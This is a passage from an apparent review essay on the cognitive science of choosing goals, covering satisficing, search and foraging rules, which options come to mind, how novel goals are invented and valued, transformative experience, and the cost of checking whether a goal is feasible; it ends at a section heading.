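Long before Weitzman, Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, doubted that people make such calculations. He proposed that they divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones and look for an option that leads to a satisfactory outcome, a strategy now known as satisficing. Psychologists call the threshold between the two the aspiration level. In his example, someone selling a house considers $15,000 an acceptable price and may have to accept or reject each offer before seeing the next. An offer of $25,000 would be better than one of $16,000, but the seller may never have both to choose from.

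Satisficing can greatly reduce the thinking a choice requires. Simon tried a version of it on two chess positions in which looking ahead eight moves for each player would involve about 10²⁴ possible sequences. He looked for a clearly winning position and checked only the sequences that led there, so he needed to examine fewer than 100 for each starting position.

If all the boxes are alike, Pandora is a satisficer whose aspiration level is z. She opens boxes until she finds a reward above z, then stops. Weitzman derives this level from the cost of looking and the odds of success, whereas Simon points out that his procedure doesn't require an explicit estimate of what more information would cost. This saves effort, because it takes thought to calculate z and to decide how carefully to calculate it.

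But a badly chosen aspiration level can lead to too much searching or too little. A cook who won't settle for less than 12 will inspect an average of two and a half dishes to find one, which uses up 7.5 points. The dish will rate 16 on average, so a cook who makes it only once is left with 8.5 points, less than the 10 from making the risotto. A cook satisfied with 8 will never look beyond the risotto, even with a hundred dinners ahead.

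An experimenter could tell the two strategies apart by increasing the number of times people can use whatever they find. People who follow Weitzman's rule should become harder to satisfy, while satisficers should not, unless the increase also changes their aspiration level (what they consider good enough). It probably does, so the test works best if the experimenter measures aspiration levels separately.

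### Moving on when rewards run down

Animals that search for food face a similar decision. A bird eating berries from a bush finds fewer and fewer of them, and flying to another bush takes time. According to biologist Eric Charnov's 1976 marginal value theorem, the bird should leave when the rate at which it expects to find food in the bush falls below its average rate across the whole environment, including travel time.

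In *Model-based planning in structured foraging environments*, Zalabak, Bustamante and Kool (2026) tested people in a game of this kind, with treasure chests on three islands. Suppose, with numbers close to theirs, that every chest gives 15 coins on the first harvest and each later harvest gives 12 per cent less than the one before. A harvest takes 3 seconds and sailing to another island takes 10. The best plan is to harvest six times and leave, which brings about 67 coins in 28 seconds, including the sailing, or 7.2 coins every 3 seconds. The sixth harvest yields 7.9 coins, which is above that average, but a seventh would yield only 7.0.

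The theorem, like Weitzman's rule, compares the current option with a threshold. Its threshold is easier to find, because the agent needs only a running average of past rewards and doesn't have to imagine what it might discover. The theorem also applies to options that get worse with use, as goals sometimes do when, for example, guests tire of a dish. If the risotto drops from 10 to 9, it falls below the reservation value of 9.05, and the cook should look for something new even for a single dinner.

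In the foraging problem, however, the agent gives up its current patch and comes upon another of the same general quality, without choosing which. The cook can keep the risotto while looking and return to it later. People seem to use what they know about the alternatives. Participants in the island game could choose between two boats, each of which usually went to a particular island. They left an island sooner when they expected the other islands to be rich than when they expected them to be poor. The effect was stronger in participants who planned more when choosing boats. A running average of past rewards alone would not produce this pattern.

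### When time is running out

If people follow the search rule, they should prefer the familiar as an ending approaches. The best evidence comes from choices among restaurants, songs and other experiences. These are not goals in the full sense, because people can usually enjoy them without making a plan or learning a skill.

Winet and O'Brien (2023), in *Ending on a familiar note*, ran eight experiments with 5,889 people and found that they were more likely to choose something familiar when an ending was near. Winet's doctoral dissertation, *Essays on Novelty and Familiarity Seeking in Temporal and Social Contexts* (2023), describes the experiments in detail. In one, people wrote about how many or how few chances they would have to eat out over the next month, then chose a restaurant gift card. Among those who wrote about having few chances, 67 per cent chose a restaurant they already knew,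 compared with 49 per cent of the others. Another experiment followed 257 people who planned to give something up at New Year, such as sweets or shopping. In late December, 68 per cent chose a task about something familiar from the category they were about to give up, compared with 44 per cent a month later.

In an experiment with 580 people, some learned that they would have to stop listening to music for a week. Before the week began, everyone chose between hearing an old favourite and a new song they had been wanting to try. Of those facing the week without music, 60 per cent chose the favourite, compared with 40 per cent of the others. The search rule predicts a difference in this direction, but its size is hard to explain by the number of remaining uses alone. Someone who finds a good song today can still enjoy it for years after a week's break, so the break hardly changes how much finding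 it is worth. Participants may have ignored everything beyond the week, or knowing that they were about to stop listening may have changed what they wanted from the song.

Winet argues for the latter. People facing an ending said they cared more about a safe bet, and in particular about having a personally meaningful experience. In the clearest test, 2,004 people rated a walk along a route they had to take. On a scale from −5 to 5, a sentimental connection to the route raised its rating by about 1.1 points during the season and by more than 2.5 points when the walk was the last of the season. The effect of interesting sights, smells and sounds grew much less, from 1.9 points to 2.2. Nobody was deciding whether to explore, so a lower value of new information can't explain the difference.

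The evidence from people's stated reasons is weaker. In the music experiment, a programming error meant that everyone facing the ending gave their reason after choosing, so some may have been justifying the choice they had made. Still, the walking experiment gives good reason to think that an ending can raise the value of a familiar experience as well as reduce the number of future uses. For the cook, the risotto might be worth 10 on an ordinary evening and 13 on the last evening before moving away. We can use 13 in Weitzman's rule, but the rule doesn't explain the increase. It also leaves out the wish for a safe bet, because it treats a certain 10 as exactly as good as a gamble worth 10 on average.

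Research on goals in the full sense is mixed. Schwoerer et al. (2020) describe a theory that people pursue knowledge and other future-oriented goals when time seems unlimited, and turn to their present emotions when an ending is near. Acquiring knowledge resembles inspecting a new goal because both take effort now and bring much of their benefit later. But Winet cites findings that people also try new things when an ending is near. People approaching the end of a stage of life are more likely to run their first marathon, and people about to move away are more likely to visit local landmarks they have never seen.

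These cases may not conflict with the search rule. Many of those people had probably already thought of the marathon or the landmark and believed it was worthwhile, so they had little left to discover. An approaching deadline gave them a reason to stop putting it off. The search rule applies most directly to goals that a person would first have to think of, evaluate or learn to reach. A fair test would vary how often people can use such a goal without also telling them that something is ending.

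### When everything is uncertain

Weitzman's rule makes uncertainty attractive, because an agent can keep a good surprise and reject a bad one. Abir, Shadlen and Shohamy (2026), in *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, found that people are attracted to uncertainty only up to a point. Four tables each held two decks of coloured cards, and 194 participants tried to learn which deck on each table contained more of a given colour. On every turn they chose between two of the tables and turned over a card. They earned nothing while exploring, but after an unpredictable number of turns they took a test that paid 25 cents for each correct answer, so their only reason to explore was to learn.

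Participants usually chose the table they knew less about. When they knew almost nothing about either table, which was the case on about a fifth of turns, they chose the one they knew slightly better. The switch came at a combined uncertainty of 1.28 nats (a unit of information), close to the 1.39 nats that would mean complete ignorance about both tables.

Abir and colleagues suggest that people avoid the less familiar table to save mental effort. Participants tended to return to the table they had just chosen, and made those repeat choices faster. Forgetting, by contrast, made choices more random when participants had not seen either table for a long time, which suggests that confusion alone does not explain the avoidance. However, the researchers could not directly test whether avoidance saved time, because the turns with the most uncertainty were also the hardest. The better learners avoided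 uncertainty more, but among people equally drawn to uncertainty in general, those who avoided it more when it was highest did worse on the test.

The search rule is consistent with these results if thinking takes more effort when a person knows very little. The cook expecting two dinners would gain 5 points from a search that takes 3 points' worth of effort. If the cook knew so little about cooking that each new recipe took 6 points' worth of effort to understand, the search would not be worthwhile. But Abir and colleagues did not measure this effort separately, so their results are also consistent with a simple dislike of being lost. Better evidence comes from experiments they cite in which researchers made thinking harder. People choosing among slot machines explored less under time pressure or while doing another mental task, even though the machines were just as worth exploring.

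## Which goals come to mind

Weitzman's searcher, Pandora, can see all her boxes and only has to decide which to open, but someone choosing a goal can't see all the possible goals. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, imagine a person who considers goals in alphabetical order, starting with absconding with an aardvark, then with an abacus, and so on to the letter X. Nobody would have time to consider more than a small share of the goals under A. The list is also endless, because adding a condition to any goal makes a new one. Making risotto can become making risotto for six, and then making risotto for six using only what is in the fridge.

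The cook can work out a reservation value for hand-pulled noodles only after thinking of them. Most possible goals never come to mind, so the cook never compares them. Picking a few at random would not help much. If the cook could make 1,000 dishes and considered four at random, the chance of including any of the ten best would be about 4 per cent. People usually do better than that, so they must have some way to think of good options first without much time or computation.

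### Remembered values and fresh ones

If the cook judges steak by how much guests liked it at past dinners, the estimate leaves out tonight's vegetarian guest. Simulating the evening would take that guest into account. Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021), in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, propose that people use both methods. Remembered averages, which they call cached values, determine which few options come to mind. People then work out how good each of those options would be in the present situation and choose among them on that basis.

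Their simulations show why this could work well. An agent has 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Looking up a remembered value takes no time, working out an action's present value takes 1 unit, and carrying out an action takes 25. An agent that works out all 1,000 values finds the best action but has time to do it only once. An agent that always does whatever it remembers as best can act 41 times. An agent that works out present values for only the five actions it remembers as best, then does the best of those, takes 30 units each time and can act 34 times. If remembered and present values have a correlation of 0.5, the action it picks is worth about 50% more than the remembered favourite (measured from the average action), so it gains about a quarter more in total than by always choosing the favourite.

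In this setting, the best number of options to consider ranged from 2 to 12 across the imperfect correlations that Morris and colleagues tried. It was never best to consider every option. Acting on memory alone was best when the situation never changed, and also when actions took very little time and memory was a good guide.

Unlike people, the simulated agent has an accurate remembered value for each of its 1,000 actions, so none of them is novel to it.

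### Nine experiments on what people think of

Morris and colleagues tested the proposal in nine experiments with 3,972 people. The researchers needed decisions for which past experience was a poor guide, because otherwise remembered and present values would favor the same options. In one experiment, 185 people imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid foods that were moist, contained seeds or needed a lot of chewing. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner to cook. Then they listed every food that had come to mind, including any they had rejected immediately, and rated how much they liked each one in general and how well it suited the restrictions.

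Of the foods that came to mind, people liked 66 per cent more than average and 13 per cent less. The restrictions had a weaker influence at this stage, with 49 per cent of the foods suiting them better than average and 33 per cent worse. But 85 per cent of the foods people chose suited the restrictions better than average, and how much they liked a food in general had no clear effect on whether they picked it from the candidates. The results were similar when people chose a dinner for a friend on crutches and would not eat any of it themselves.

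A simpler explanation for the food results is that people may just know more dishes they like, because they learn to cook what they like. The researchers could not list every food that each person might have thought of, so they had to make assumptions. They avoided this problem in another set of experiments by using the months of the year, since everyone knows all twelve.

People first learned that each month was worth between 1 and 12 points, assigned at random. They then had 25 seconds to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet, and a better answer earned more money. The researchers stressed that the points had nothing to do with this task. Even so, in three experiments with 1,023 people, months that had been worth more were more likely to come to mind, though each extra point raised the odds by only 2 or 3 per cent. Once people had thought of a month, its old points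 had no detectable effect on whether they chose it.

Whether an option comes to mind seems to depend more on how much people value it than on how often they have chosen it. Morris and colleagues asked people how often they ate each food. Frequency predicted which foods came to mind, but liking predicted it almost three times as strongly. In one of the month experiments, they varied how often people chose certain months without varying the points, and found no detectable effect of frequency.

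The very worst months also came to mind more often than middling ones. In a larger experiment, half of the 1,787 participants learned months that lost them points. For this half, a month's value had no detectable effect on whether it came to mind. Perhaps only remembered gains bring options to mind, or perhaps people tend to think of both good options and extreme ones, and the two tendencies cancelled out.

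In one experiment, 387 people were asked to name either the meal they would most want someone to cook for them or the meal they would least want. People looking for a bad meal were more than six times as likely to think of one they liked as people looking for a good meal were to think of one they disliked. Apparently, people cannot search their memories for bad options as easily as for good ones. The effect was weaker in a version that used months instead of meals, and it was significant in only one of two rounds of data.

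All nine experiments relied on people remembering what they had just been thinking. Together they are good evidence that past value affects which options people think of, but weaker evidence that it is the main influence. Morris and colleagues accept that people also search by relevant features, as when someone who can't chew thinks of soup.

### How this favours familiar goals

Suppose the cook remembers risotto as a 10, roast chicken as a 9 and vegetable curry as an 8, and has never made noodles. Only the three known dishes come to mind, and the cook compares them fairly and makes the risotto, though the noodles might have been a 14. The cook has no preference for familiar dishes and never decided against noodles, but to an observer looks just like someone devoted to risotto.

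The experiment suggested earlier, giving the cook a recipe, ingredients and a lesson, would not fully separate these causes because it also brings noodles to the cook's attention. We should first just mention noodles. If the cook then finds a recipe and switches, the obstacle was that noodles had not come to mind. If the cook switches only after getting the recipe and the lesson, the obstacle was the work of learning to make noodles.

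Morris and colleagues' results support one kind of explanation based on limited time and computation. In the month experiments, the old points influenced people even though they knew the points were irrelevant. This looks like a fixed habit of thought that works well on average, which evolution or long experience could have produced. Someone who weighed the pros and cons afresh each time would have ignored the points.

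### A habit of choosing a goal

People can choose goals, as well as actions, out of habit. Kool and colleagues give the example of a journalist who can habitually choose the goal of getting interviews, because it was a good goal yesterday, but has to plan each interview separately.

*Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (Cushman and Morris, 2015) uses a task designed to detect this kind of habit. Players choose between two actions drawn from a set of four. Actions 1 and 3 usually lead to a blue state, and actions 2 and 4 usually lead to a red one. Each action also has the same low probability of leading to a green state instead. Suppose a player chooses action 1, presumably to reach blue, but lands on green and is rewarded there. What should the player do when action 1 is not available?

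- A player with only a habit of action has learned to repeat action 1. This gives no reason to choose action 3.
- A player who plans everything knows that all four actions are equally likely to lead to green, so the reward gives no reason to choose action 3 either.
- A player with a habit of choosing goals has learned that aiming for blue pays off, and will choose action 3 because it also leads to blue.

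Across several experiments, people became more likely to choose action 3 after such a reward. They also had to plan, because they could work out that action 3 led to blue only from what they knew about the task. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (Morris and Cushman, 2019) discusses a rival explanation of habits, in which people plan using whole chains of actions. On its own, that explanation would not easily account for the result, because a chain that begins with action 1 does not help someone choosing action 3.

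The players had only two goals to choose from, and the task kept presenting them with both. The experiments therefore show that people can choose between known goals by habit, but not that habit determines which goals they think of. They also don't show whether people rely on the habit because planning takes effort. Kool and colleagues suggest testing this by raising the rewards. In related experiments, people planned more when the rewards were five times as large, but only in a task where planning earned more. If larger rewards also made people rely less on habitual goals, that would suggest that they weigh the effort of planning against what they could gain.

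### Obvious answers that people miss

Many options are only partly familiar. People can guess how good such an option is from similar ones, and a wrong guess can keep a good option from coming to mind. Zhang, Langenkamp and colleagues (2025) studied this with a train-yard puzzle in *Similar failures of consideration arise in human and machine planning*. Players had five moves to push cargo onto targets and keep trains from hitting it. Each piece of cargo was worth one or two points. Players could flip a switch to turn a train, and any collision stopped the train.

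During 60 practice rounds, players often saved cargo by switching a train away, while pushing cargo in front of a train only lost points. They then met two new kinds of puzzle. In "switch sacrifice" puzzles, the best move was to divert a train from valuable cargo into cheap cargo. In "push sacrifice" puzzles, it was to push cheap cargo in front of the train to protect valuable cargo. Both meant losing cheap cargo to save something better, but players found the switch much more often:

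| Experiment and conditions | Switch sacrifice solved | Push sacrifice solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1: players had to wait 7 seconds before moving | 94.5% | 62.5% |
| 2: players had to wait 7 seconds before moving | 96.3% | 59.7% |
| 2: players had to finish within 7 seconds | 84.3% | 36.9% |
| 3: 7-second limit, with practice | 66.0% | 17.4% |
| 3: 7-second limit, without practice | 53.1% | 15.6% |

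Zhang and colleagues argue that players who missed the push had not thought of it, because anyone who did would immediately see that it was best. If players had thought of pushing cargo under a train but disliked doing it, that would not explain why extra time helped so much, and they were willing to sacrifice cargo with a switch. Players also became about 13 per cent more likely to solve push puzzles after solving their first one, as if they had discovered a new possibility. However, the researchers didn't ask players what they had considered, so the evidence is indirect.

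A computer planner made the same mistake. It used a neural network to estimate the value of each move from past examples, then simulated sequences of moves, beginning with those the network rated highly. The network overrated the sacrificial switch, but this did no harm because the planner simulated the switch and found that it was still the best move, though worth less than expected. The network also underrated the sacrificial push, so the planner often didn't simulate it and didn't find the error. When the researchers removed the network, the planner no longer had special difficulty with pushes. Practice didn't help people with pushes, though it didn't harm them in this way.

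The same asymmetry can affect goals. A cook who has learned that burning food ruins it may never think of charring an aubergine until its skin is black, although this is how to make a good smoky dip. But a cook who overrates soufflés will try one and discover the mistake. An agent that relies on past successes will therefore tend to overlook new goals that resemble its failures, though it may readily think of ones that resemble its successes.

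### How people invent goals

Remembering what worked explains how people think of old goals, but not how they think of one that nobody has pursued. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, propose that people build new goals out of reusable parts, as a programmer builds a program. They put people in a virtual child's bedroom full of toys and asked them to invent a game for one player, with a scoring system. This produced 98 usable games, which the researchers translated by hand into a small programming language. One participant's game was to throw a ball against a wall and catch it. In words, its program is roughly:

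1. Find a moment when the player is holding a ball.
2. Follow the ball while it is moving and the player isn't holding it.
3. Check that it touches a wall during this time.
4. Check that the player then catches or touches it.
5. Give one point each time all this happens.

A computer can run the program on a record of what a player did and work out the score, which Davidson and colleagues call the reward. Changing the third and fourth steps so that the ball has to land in a bin makes a different game. A few parts can therefore produce many goals. With five things to throw, four surfaces to bounce them off and five places for them to land, 14 parts make 100 games.

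The participants' games shared many parts. Ignoring which objects were involved, Davidson and colleagues found 126 different structures in the programs. The five most common made up 47.5 per cent of all occurrences, while half of the 126 occurred only once. People also used common sense about which parts go together. They threw balls and stacked blocks, and a few threw blocks, but nobody proposed stacking balls.

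Davidson and colleagues then built a model that generates games. They made 1,024 damaged copies of each human game by replacing part of its program at random. The model scores a game as a weighted sum of 89 features, such as its length and whether its parts refer to one another, and the researchers adjusted the weights so that human games scored higher than damaged ones. Two features measure whether players had ever done the kinds of things the game requires, which is a rough substitute for planning how to do them. The model starts with random programs, repeatedly alters or combines them, and keeps the highest-scoring game of each of 2,000 types. The human games belonged to only 47 of these types.

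One hundred people rated a mixture of human and computer-made games without knowing which were which. When the computer's games were of the same types as the human ones, the ratings showed no significant differences in how fun, creative or human-like they were. People found the computer's games of other types harder to understand, less fun and less human-like. One of these gave points for stacking blocks and took away four points for every golf ball the player threw into a bin, rules that each make some sense but don't belong together. Games that the model scored higher also tended to seem less creative, so the model is better at capturing typical games than original ones.

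The study shows that a language of reusable parts can describe and produce human-like goals. It provides less evidence that people think of goals this way, and very little about how much effort it takes. Participants looked for a new game because the researchers asked for one, and successful participants spent about 44 minutes on the whole task. Everyone had similar toys, which could explain some of the parts their games shared. Because each person invented only one game, the researchers could not see whether people reuse parts of their own earlier goals. Davidson and colleagues point out that their model ignores limits on people's time and computation, and that these limits might make short programs easier to think of. They suggest that language models might help to produce games whose parts fit together better.

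### Degrees of novelty

Novelty comes in degrees partly because people can build new goals from familiar parts. Someone who throws balls into a bin on the floor has little to work out when the bin is on the bed. We could measure how novel a goal is by counting the parts a person has never used before, and predict that people short of time will invent goals with few new parts. But the count depends on what we treat as a part. Davidson and colleagues added to their programming language when they found games it couldn't describe, and another language might use one part to describe what theirs describes with three. A structure that appears only once in 98 games may also be familiar to the person who used it.

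Familiarity with a goal's parts also doesn't determine how much work remains. The program for a new throwing game includes a test of success, and the player's existing skill may provide most of a plan. The game's value is harder to work out from its parts, as the game with blocks and golf balls shows. Davidson and colleagues mention Gareth Wild, who set himself the goal of parking in every space in one supermarket's car park. He presumably knew how to park, and he could use a list of spaces to check when he had finished, but it was unusual to decide that the goal was worth pursuing.

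## Judging the worth of an untried goal

The cook has now thought of making hand-pulled noodles, but has no memories of making them. The cook therefore has to learn both how to recognise success and how much it would be worth.

### Learning what counts as success

In *Reward Function Compression Facilitates Goal-Dependent Reinforcement Learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2025) measured how well people learn from an unfamiliar kind of success. They analysed six experiments with 390 students, who learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some blocks, a right answer earned "+1" and a wrong one "+0". In others, the screen showed two abstract images before each turn, one labelled "Goal" and the other "Nongoal", and the right key produced the goal image. Both kinds of feedback carry the same information, so people would learn equally well from either if they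 could attach value to any outcome without effort.

People learned less from the images than from points. When the two images changed on every turn, they chose the right key 67 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent when they earned points. (Guessing would give 33 per cent.) They apparently knew when they had succeeded, because after each answer they had to press another key if the goal image had appeared, and they responded correctly 95 per cent of the time.

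In the model that Molinaro and Collins used, a learner has an estimate Q of how good each key is for each picture, and moves it towards the reward r after every answer:

new Q = Q + α(r − Q).

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. For example, with made-up values and no forgetting, a learner whose estimate starts at 1/3 needs four successes to raise it above 0.8 if α is 0.3, but eight if α is 0.15. The model fitted best when α differed between kinds of feedback.

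Molinaro and Collins suggest that the cause is working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. People use it to hold the current goal and judge the outcome, which leaves less for learning the keys. If the same goals repeat and share a simple feature, people can replace the separate images with a short rule, such as "purple means success". Molinaro and Collins call this reward function compression. People can then store the rule in long-term memory and apply it with little effort.

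In one experiment, 54 people saw one to four pairs of images in a block. Accuracy fell as the number of pairs rose, even though only one pair mattered on each turn and the screen showed that pair just beforehand. But with more pairs, people also saw each one less often and could confuse one with another.

A second experiment therefore kept the number of images the same. It used eight figures that differed in shape, colour and fill, and four of them were goals. In some blocks a single feature identified the goals, for example if all the full figures were goals and all the empty ones were not. In others people had to consider all three features. The goals might be a full purple square, a full yellow triangle, an empty purple triangle and an empty yellow square, which no simple rule separates from the other four. People learned better when one feature was enough. The table compares this result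 with those of four other experiments:

| What differed | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| How long a pair of images lasted (two experiments) | Whole experiment: 77% | One turn: 67% |
| Whether one feature identified the goals (last block) | Yes: 71% | No: 61% |
| Whether the "Goal" label stayed with the same image | Always: 62% | Swapped half the time: 55% |
| How often a pair came back | 75% of turns: 66% | 25% of turns: 64% |

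The last difference was not significant, so repetition alone seems to do little. Swapping the labels harmed learning, which would not have happened if people had judged each outcome only by that turn's label.

The evidence for compression is still indirect. When no single feature identified the goals, people also made more mistakes in recognising them. Molinaro and Collins discount these mistakes as an explanation for poorer learning because people whose recognition suffered more did not learn significantly worse, but with only 51 people, the study could easily have missed a modest link. People who recognised goals faster also tended to learn better, but the better learning may have caused the faster recognition, since someone who expects to succeed is ready to respond.

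### An effort that falls with practice

If the explanation is right, a new goal takes extra effort to evaluate even after someone has adopted it, and this effort falls with practice only if success has a simple and stable test. Suppose a noodle dinner is worth 13 points to the cook and a risotto 10, and finding this out takes 3 points' worth of effort. On the first evening, the cook spends another 2 points' worth of effort judging whether the noodles have come out right. If this effort halves with each dinner, ten noodle dinners leave the cook about 23 points better off than ten risottos would. If the noodles never become easier to judge, the cook gains only 7 points.

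People short of working memory should therefore favour goals with a simple test, even over goals that matter more to them. For example, it is easier to tell whether you have finished a marathon than whether you have hosted a good dinner. Molinaro and Collins connect their results to "value capture", a philosophical term for adopting a simple measure in place of the richer values it was meant to represent. A cook who judges meals by the number of empty plates, for instance, may end up making whatever guests finish fastest.

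Practice can also make a goal more attractive. In the experiment with a single pair of images, people rated both images on a five-point scale. They liked the goal image 0.05 points more than the other at the start, but 0.65 points more at the end. This makes it harder to tell whether people return to a familiar goal to save effort or because they have come to like it.

In all six experiments, however, the researchers told people which images were goals, so nobody had to decide whether a goal was worth pursuing. The results concern the effort of recognising success.

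### Employees who chose their own targets

Bhargava and Hyde (2023), in *Partition at Your Own Risk*, studied 20,133 employees who had to choose a goal under GoalQuest, a reward scheme used at 18 large North American firms. Each employee chose one of three performance targets, usually based on their past results, for the next one to three months. A menu might offer prizes worth $100 for 100 units, $300 for 110 and $600 for 120. An employee who chose 120 and reached 119 would get nothing.

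Bhargava and Hyde estimated each employee's chances from the results of colleagues in the same group who had chosen the same target. Even employees who chose the lowest target had average chances of 41, 32 and 25 per cent of reaching the lowest, middle and highest targets. With the prizes above, the targets had expected values of $41, $96 and $150, so the highest was the best choice.

By this standard, 45 per cent of employees chose the best target, 49 per cent chose one that was too low and 6 per cent chose one that was too high. Those who chose too low but reached at least the lowest target earned $164 on average, 46 per cent less than the $303 they would have earned with the best choice. Among all employees who reached at least the lowest target, the loss was 17 per cent.

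Employees with the largest prizes chose the best target 42 per cent of the time, and those with the smallest 44 per cent. Employees with more than ten years at their firm did slightly worse than those in their first year. These results count against the idea that employees were saving themselves the effort of working out which target was best. If they had been, they should have chosen better when more money was at stake, or when long experience had taught them what they could achieve.

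Caution doesn't explain the choices much better. Bhargava and Hyde modelled employees so cautious that they would refuse a coin flip that could lose them $175, however much they could win. This model matched only 44 per cent of choices, because it wrongly predicted that many people who aimed high would aim low. Employees didn't lack confidence either. On average they gave themselves a 63 per cent chance of reaching the highest target, but only 29 per cent reached it. Allowing for the extra work that higher targets require didn't improve the predictions.

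A model in which people differ in how much they dislike losses did better, matching 71 per cent of employees' choices. But in an online version where 277 people each chose from six menus, it matched all six choices for only 29 per cent of participants.

In another experiment, people chose between targets with stated odds or between equivalent bets on a spinning wheel. Seventy per cent chose too low with the targets, and 75 per cent did with the wheel. Betting on a wheel requires no effort or knowledge of one's own ability, so unfamiliarity with the targets is unlikely to be the main cause of the low choices.

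Bhargava and Hyde's own explanation is that people compare two neighbouring targets at a time and misjudge the odds. Suppose one target pays $300 and the employee has an 80 per cent chance of reaching it, while a higher one pays $500 with a 60 per cent chance. The employee will reach neither (20 per cent), only the lower one (20 per cent) or both (60 per cent). When people divide the future into three possibilities, they tend to shift their estimates towards one-third each, an error called partition dependence. An employee who shifts them three-quarters of the way will treat the chances as 30, 30 and 40 per cent. The higher target then seems to offer a 40 per cent chance of gaining an extra $200, worth $80 on average, and a 30 per cent chance of losing $300, an average loss of $90. The employee therefore takes the lower target, although at the actual odds it is worth $240 on average and the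 higher one is worth $300.

The best evidence for partition dependence is that more people chose the best target when the odds were reworded. When a menu gave the overall chance of reaching each target, 41 per cent chose the best one, compared with 61 per cent when it gave the chance that someone who reached one target would also reach the next. In the field data, though, partition dependence alone matches only 47 per cent of choices, while simple expected value with employees' own beliefs matches 50 per cent. If the model also allows people to be wrong by up to $25 when they compare two targets, it matches 83 per cent of choices, compared with 65 per cent for a model with the same allowance but no partition dependence.

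The choices therefore look more like the result of a rough, error-prone comparison than of caution or a sensible attempt to save effort. A resource-rational agent would take more care over $4,500 than over $69, and these employees apparently didn't, although people may well compare roughly because an exact comparison takes more thought. The employees' targets also only required more of the work they already did, with a known prize and a clear test of success.

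### When only experience reveals the value

Some goals are so unlike anything a person has done that even careful thought may not reveal their worth. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, the philosopher Paul (2015) argues that people cannot rationally choose either to have a child or to remain childless based on what they think having a child would be like for them.

Paul calls such experiences transformative, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy’s *Transformative Experience* separates two changes that they involve. In an epistemic transformation, people learn what something is like and could not have learned it any other way. In a personal transformation, their central preferences and life goals change. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, sets out the assumptions behind Paul's argument, which runs roughly as follows:

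1. To choose rationally, people must estimate how good each possible outcome would be.
2. How good an outcome would be for them depends partly on what it is like to live it.
3. They can judge this only by imagining it, and they can imagine only the kinds of experience they have already had.
4. Therefore, someone who has never had a child cannot judge how good having one would be, or whether it would be better than remaining childless.

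If Paul is right, a prospective parent can't use Weitzman's search rule, because calculating a reservation price requires odds that the parent doesn't have.

The search rule also assumes that the new option and the fallback have fixed values on a single scale, which fails when pursuing a goal changes what a person values. Suppose someone rates their present life at 10 and parenthood at 8, but as a parent would rate parenthood at 15 and the old life at 6. The rule provides no way to decide between their present values, which favor remaining childless, and the values they would have as a parent, which favor having a child.

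An experience can be new in this way without making the choice difficult. People who have never eaten durian, a strong-smelling fruit, may be unable to imagine its taste, but they can try a bite and go back to apples. Parenthood is a harder choice because parents, unlike Pandora, can't reject a bad surprise, and nobody can try parenthood briefly and then return to their old life.

### Replies to Paul

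The missing odds might be estimated from other people's reports, and Villiger reviews several models that do this. Suppose that, among parents similar to the person choosing, six in ten rate parenthood at 15 and the rest at 5. Its expected value is then 11. But it is hard to know which parents are similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Sarah Moss. Suppose half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who may decline one can't assume that their own chance is 50 per cent. People considering parenthood may not know which of their characteristics matter.

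People can also reason from similar experiences. Someone who has eaten green and red grapes can make a good guess about the taste of a yellow one, and someone who helped raise a much younger sibling knows something about being a parent. Paul replies that becoming a parent might not be transformative for such a person. This reply preserves her definition, but her argument then applies to fewer people. It still applies to more extreme changes, such as gaining sight after a lifetime of blindness.

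There is also evidence against the third premise. Villiger describes a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022), which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no less accurately than their feelings about familiar ones. This suggests that transformative choices are not a special case, though people may predict both kinds of feeling poorly. A cook who trusts a forecast of how they will feel about next week's dinner would then need another reason to distrust one about parenthood.

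Other philosophers reject the central role Paul gives to what an outcome is like. A person might have children because they value family life, however it turns out to feel. Villiger objects that the unknown experience could be good or bad enough to outweigh such reasons. Paul suggests that people can choose a transformative experience to discover what it is like. But if an unknown experience can outweigh every other reason, it should be able to outweigh the value of discovery too. Her suggestion also doesn't help someone choosing between two transformative options.

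These replies deal better with missing knowledge than with changing values. Parents' reports are of limited help with changing values, because parents judge parenthood by values they acquired as parents. Standard decision theory treats the choice as highly uncertain and uses the person's present preferences. In the example above, those preferences favor remaining childless, although the person would have been glad to have had a child. Arvan, in *How to Rationally Approach Life’s Transformative Experiences*, recommends becoming resilient and accepting that people can plan their lives only up to a point. Resilience would make a bad outcome easier to bear, whichever values the person ends up with.

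## Judging whether a new goal can be reached

Deciding that hand-pulled noodles would make a better dinner than risotto does the cook little good if the dough snaps at every stretch. Whether a goal is feasible depends on the agent and the situation as well as the goal. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (2024), which deals with artificial agents, treats feasibility as a probability that varies with where the agent starts, how it acts and how many steps it may take. The noodles may be feasible for a trained chef but not for the cook, or on a free Saturday but not an hour before the guests arrive.

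The cook can work out a plan to find out in advance whether a new goal can be reached. But an agent that did this for every goal it considered would spend nearly all its time planning for goals it then rejected.

### Why there is no quick general test

A standard formal planning problem consists of a starting situation, a goal and a list of actions, each with its required conditions and its effects. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) explains that deciding whether any plan leads to the goal is PSPACE-complete, so a computer can always settle the question with a moderate amount of memory but may need an enormous amount of time. A method that was always fast could also be used to quickly solve every other problem that needs only moderate memory. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

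*On the Complexity of Case-Based Planning* proves that deciding whether a goal can be reached stays just as hard when an agent already has a plan for a nearly identical problem, even one that differs in only one condition of the starting situation. These results concern the worst case, and everyday problems are often much easier. A cook who runs out of onions, for example, can usually still make risotto. But the cook can't count on having a quick feasibility test that works for every goal.

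### Planning for 5,832 goals

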